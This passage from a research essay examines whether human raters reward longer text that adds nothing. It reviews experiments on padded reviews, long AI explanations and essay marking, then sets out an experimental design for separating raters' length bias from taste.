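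This is strong evidence that people can reward text for extra length that adds nothing. The scores for specific qualities also suggest that the evaluators made a mistake, and did not merely enjoy longer reviews. On a five-point scale, the largest increase, 0.83 points, was for whether the review covered all the required aspects. Repeating a summary doesn't cover anything new. (An evaluator with a better overall impression of a review might have raised every score, but that would not explain why coverage rose the most.)

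There were only ten reviews, and the interval reflects variation among evaluators but not how the result might differ with ten other reviews. The evaluators were volunteers who had not reviewed the papers, and people who knew the papers better might have been less impressed.

The evaluators in this experiment saw only one version of each review, while Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people both versions together. People can more easily see that a longer version adds little when they can compare it with the shorter one. That may help explain why the two experiments had opposite results, though their texts, tasks and methods of lengthening also differed.

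Raters who label preference data work under conditions that fall between those of the two experiments. They see two responses side by side, but the responses usually say different things, so comparing them does not make padding obvious. Neither experiment shows how much padding would influence these raters.

### Longer explanations and longer essays

Length can also affect whether people believe an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement of the model's confidence.

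People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, but the longer text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A correct answer had a 54% chance of receiving a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one when explanations were long, compared with 57% when there was no explanation. A rater could therefore choose a wrong answer over a right one because its explanation is longer, but nobody in this study chose between two answers.

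*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) reports that longer written explanations helped people judge whether a system's answers were correct, but longer spoken ones made their judgments less accurate. An experimenter therefore can't assume that added explanation has no value.

It is unclear whose judgment should be the standard for marking essays. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) had 84 trainee teachers mark student essays that professional raters had already scored. They chose the essays so that length and professional score were unrelated, but did not edit them, so the long and short ones could still differ in other ways.

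The trainees gave length less credit than the professionals had. The researchers describe this as undervaluing length, but the professionals may have overvalued it. If the professionals gave long essays an extra half point for length, a long essay with a score of 3 would be worse than a short essay with the same score, and an unbiased trainee would mark it lower. Experience doesn't settle who was right. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons in which the link between length and score was slightly stronger among experienced raters than among novices.

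### A design for testing raters

A sound experiment would use responses from the dataset in question and test raters under the conditions in which people originally labelled it, including the same interface, pay and time limits. For each selected response, the experimenter would prepare five versions:

| Version | How to make it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same-length | Reword the response without adding or removing any claims | The effect of rewriting, as a baseline |
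| Padded | Add words but no new claims | Whether raters reward extra words |
| Elaborated | Add relevant reasons or examples that someone has checked | How much raters reward useful detail |
| Condensed | Make the same claims in fewer words | Whether raters penalize brevity |
| Cut | Remove claims that the user needs | Whether raters notice missing content |

Raters would compare each version with the same other response, so any difference in how often they prefer each version must come from the edit or from chance. The experiment would exclude the original because it alone has not been rewritten. Fein and colleagues used a similar design for reward models, comparing a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer with the same incorrect one.

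Without the cut version, a rater who guesses could look unbiased. Soumik used both expanded and shortened responses to test LLM judges, and the same reasoning applies to people. A rater who goes by length alone will prefer the padded version to the baseline and the baseline to the cut version. A careful rater will also prefer the baseline to the cut version but has no reason to prefer the padded version to the baseline. A rater who guesses will show no preference in either comparison.

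Before rating begins, people who will not be raters should independently list the claims in each version. If the padded version contains a claim that the baseline lacks, the experimenter should fix or discard the padded version. The checkers should also confirm that the versions are equally clear and correct, since stiff or confusing padding could hide a preference for length.

The experimenter also needs to write down what counts as better before seeing any results. Wang and colleagues' guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference are a partial example. Raters judge a response's length against what the prompt calls for, so a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question counts as succinct. But under the guidelines, a response counts as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from useful detail, so an experiment on length bias would need a separate rule for whether the added text helps the user.

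Each rater should see only one randomly assigned version of a given response, and the left-right order should also be random. Mixing ordinary pairs in with the edited ones would make it harder for raters to guess the experiment's purpose, which experimenters should not reveal until it is over.

Detecting a small effect takes many judgments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in win rate from 50% to 58%, an experimenter would need about 600 independent judgments of each version. Detecting a rise from 50% to 53% would take about 4,350. Repeated judgments by the same person or of the same response provide less information, so an experiment that uses them would need more.

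To distinguish error from taste, a second group from the same pool of raters would judge the same pairs with as much time as they wanted. Before choosing, they would mark what each sentence adds. Using new people matters because the first group might remember their earlier choices and stick to them. Here are two possible outcomes for the padded version:

| Reading conditions | Same-length version wins | Padded version wins | Effect of padding |
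|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
| Careful reading, first possible outcome | 50% | 51% | 1 point |
| Careful reading, second possible outcome | 50% | 57% | 7 points |

In the first outcome, the preference for padding nearly disappears when raters read carefully, so most of it was a mistake by their own standard. In the second, the preference remains, which suggests that they like the longer version for reasons such as its tone. Those 7 points would still count as bias under a written standard that gives padding no value, but giving raters more time would do little to remove them.

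Careful reading matters even more for the elaborated version, because useful detail should raise the win rate and the written standard probably doesn't specify by how much. If elaboration raises the win rate by 20 points when raters read as they ordinarily do and by 15 when they read carefully, hurried raters give the longer version about 5 points too much credit by their own standard.
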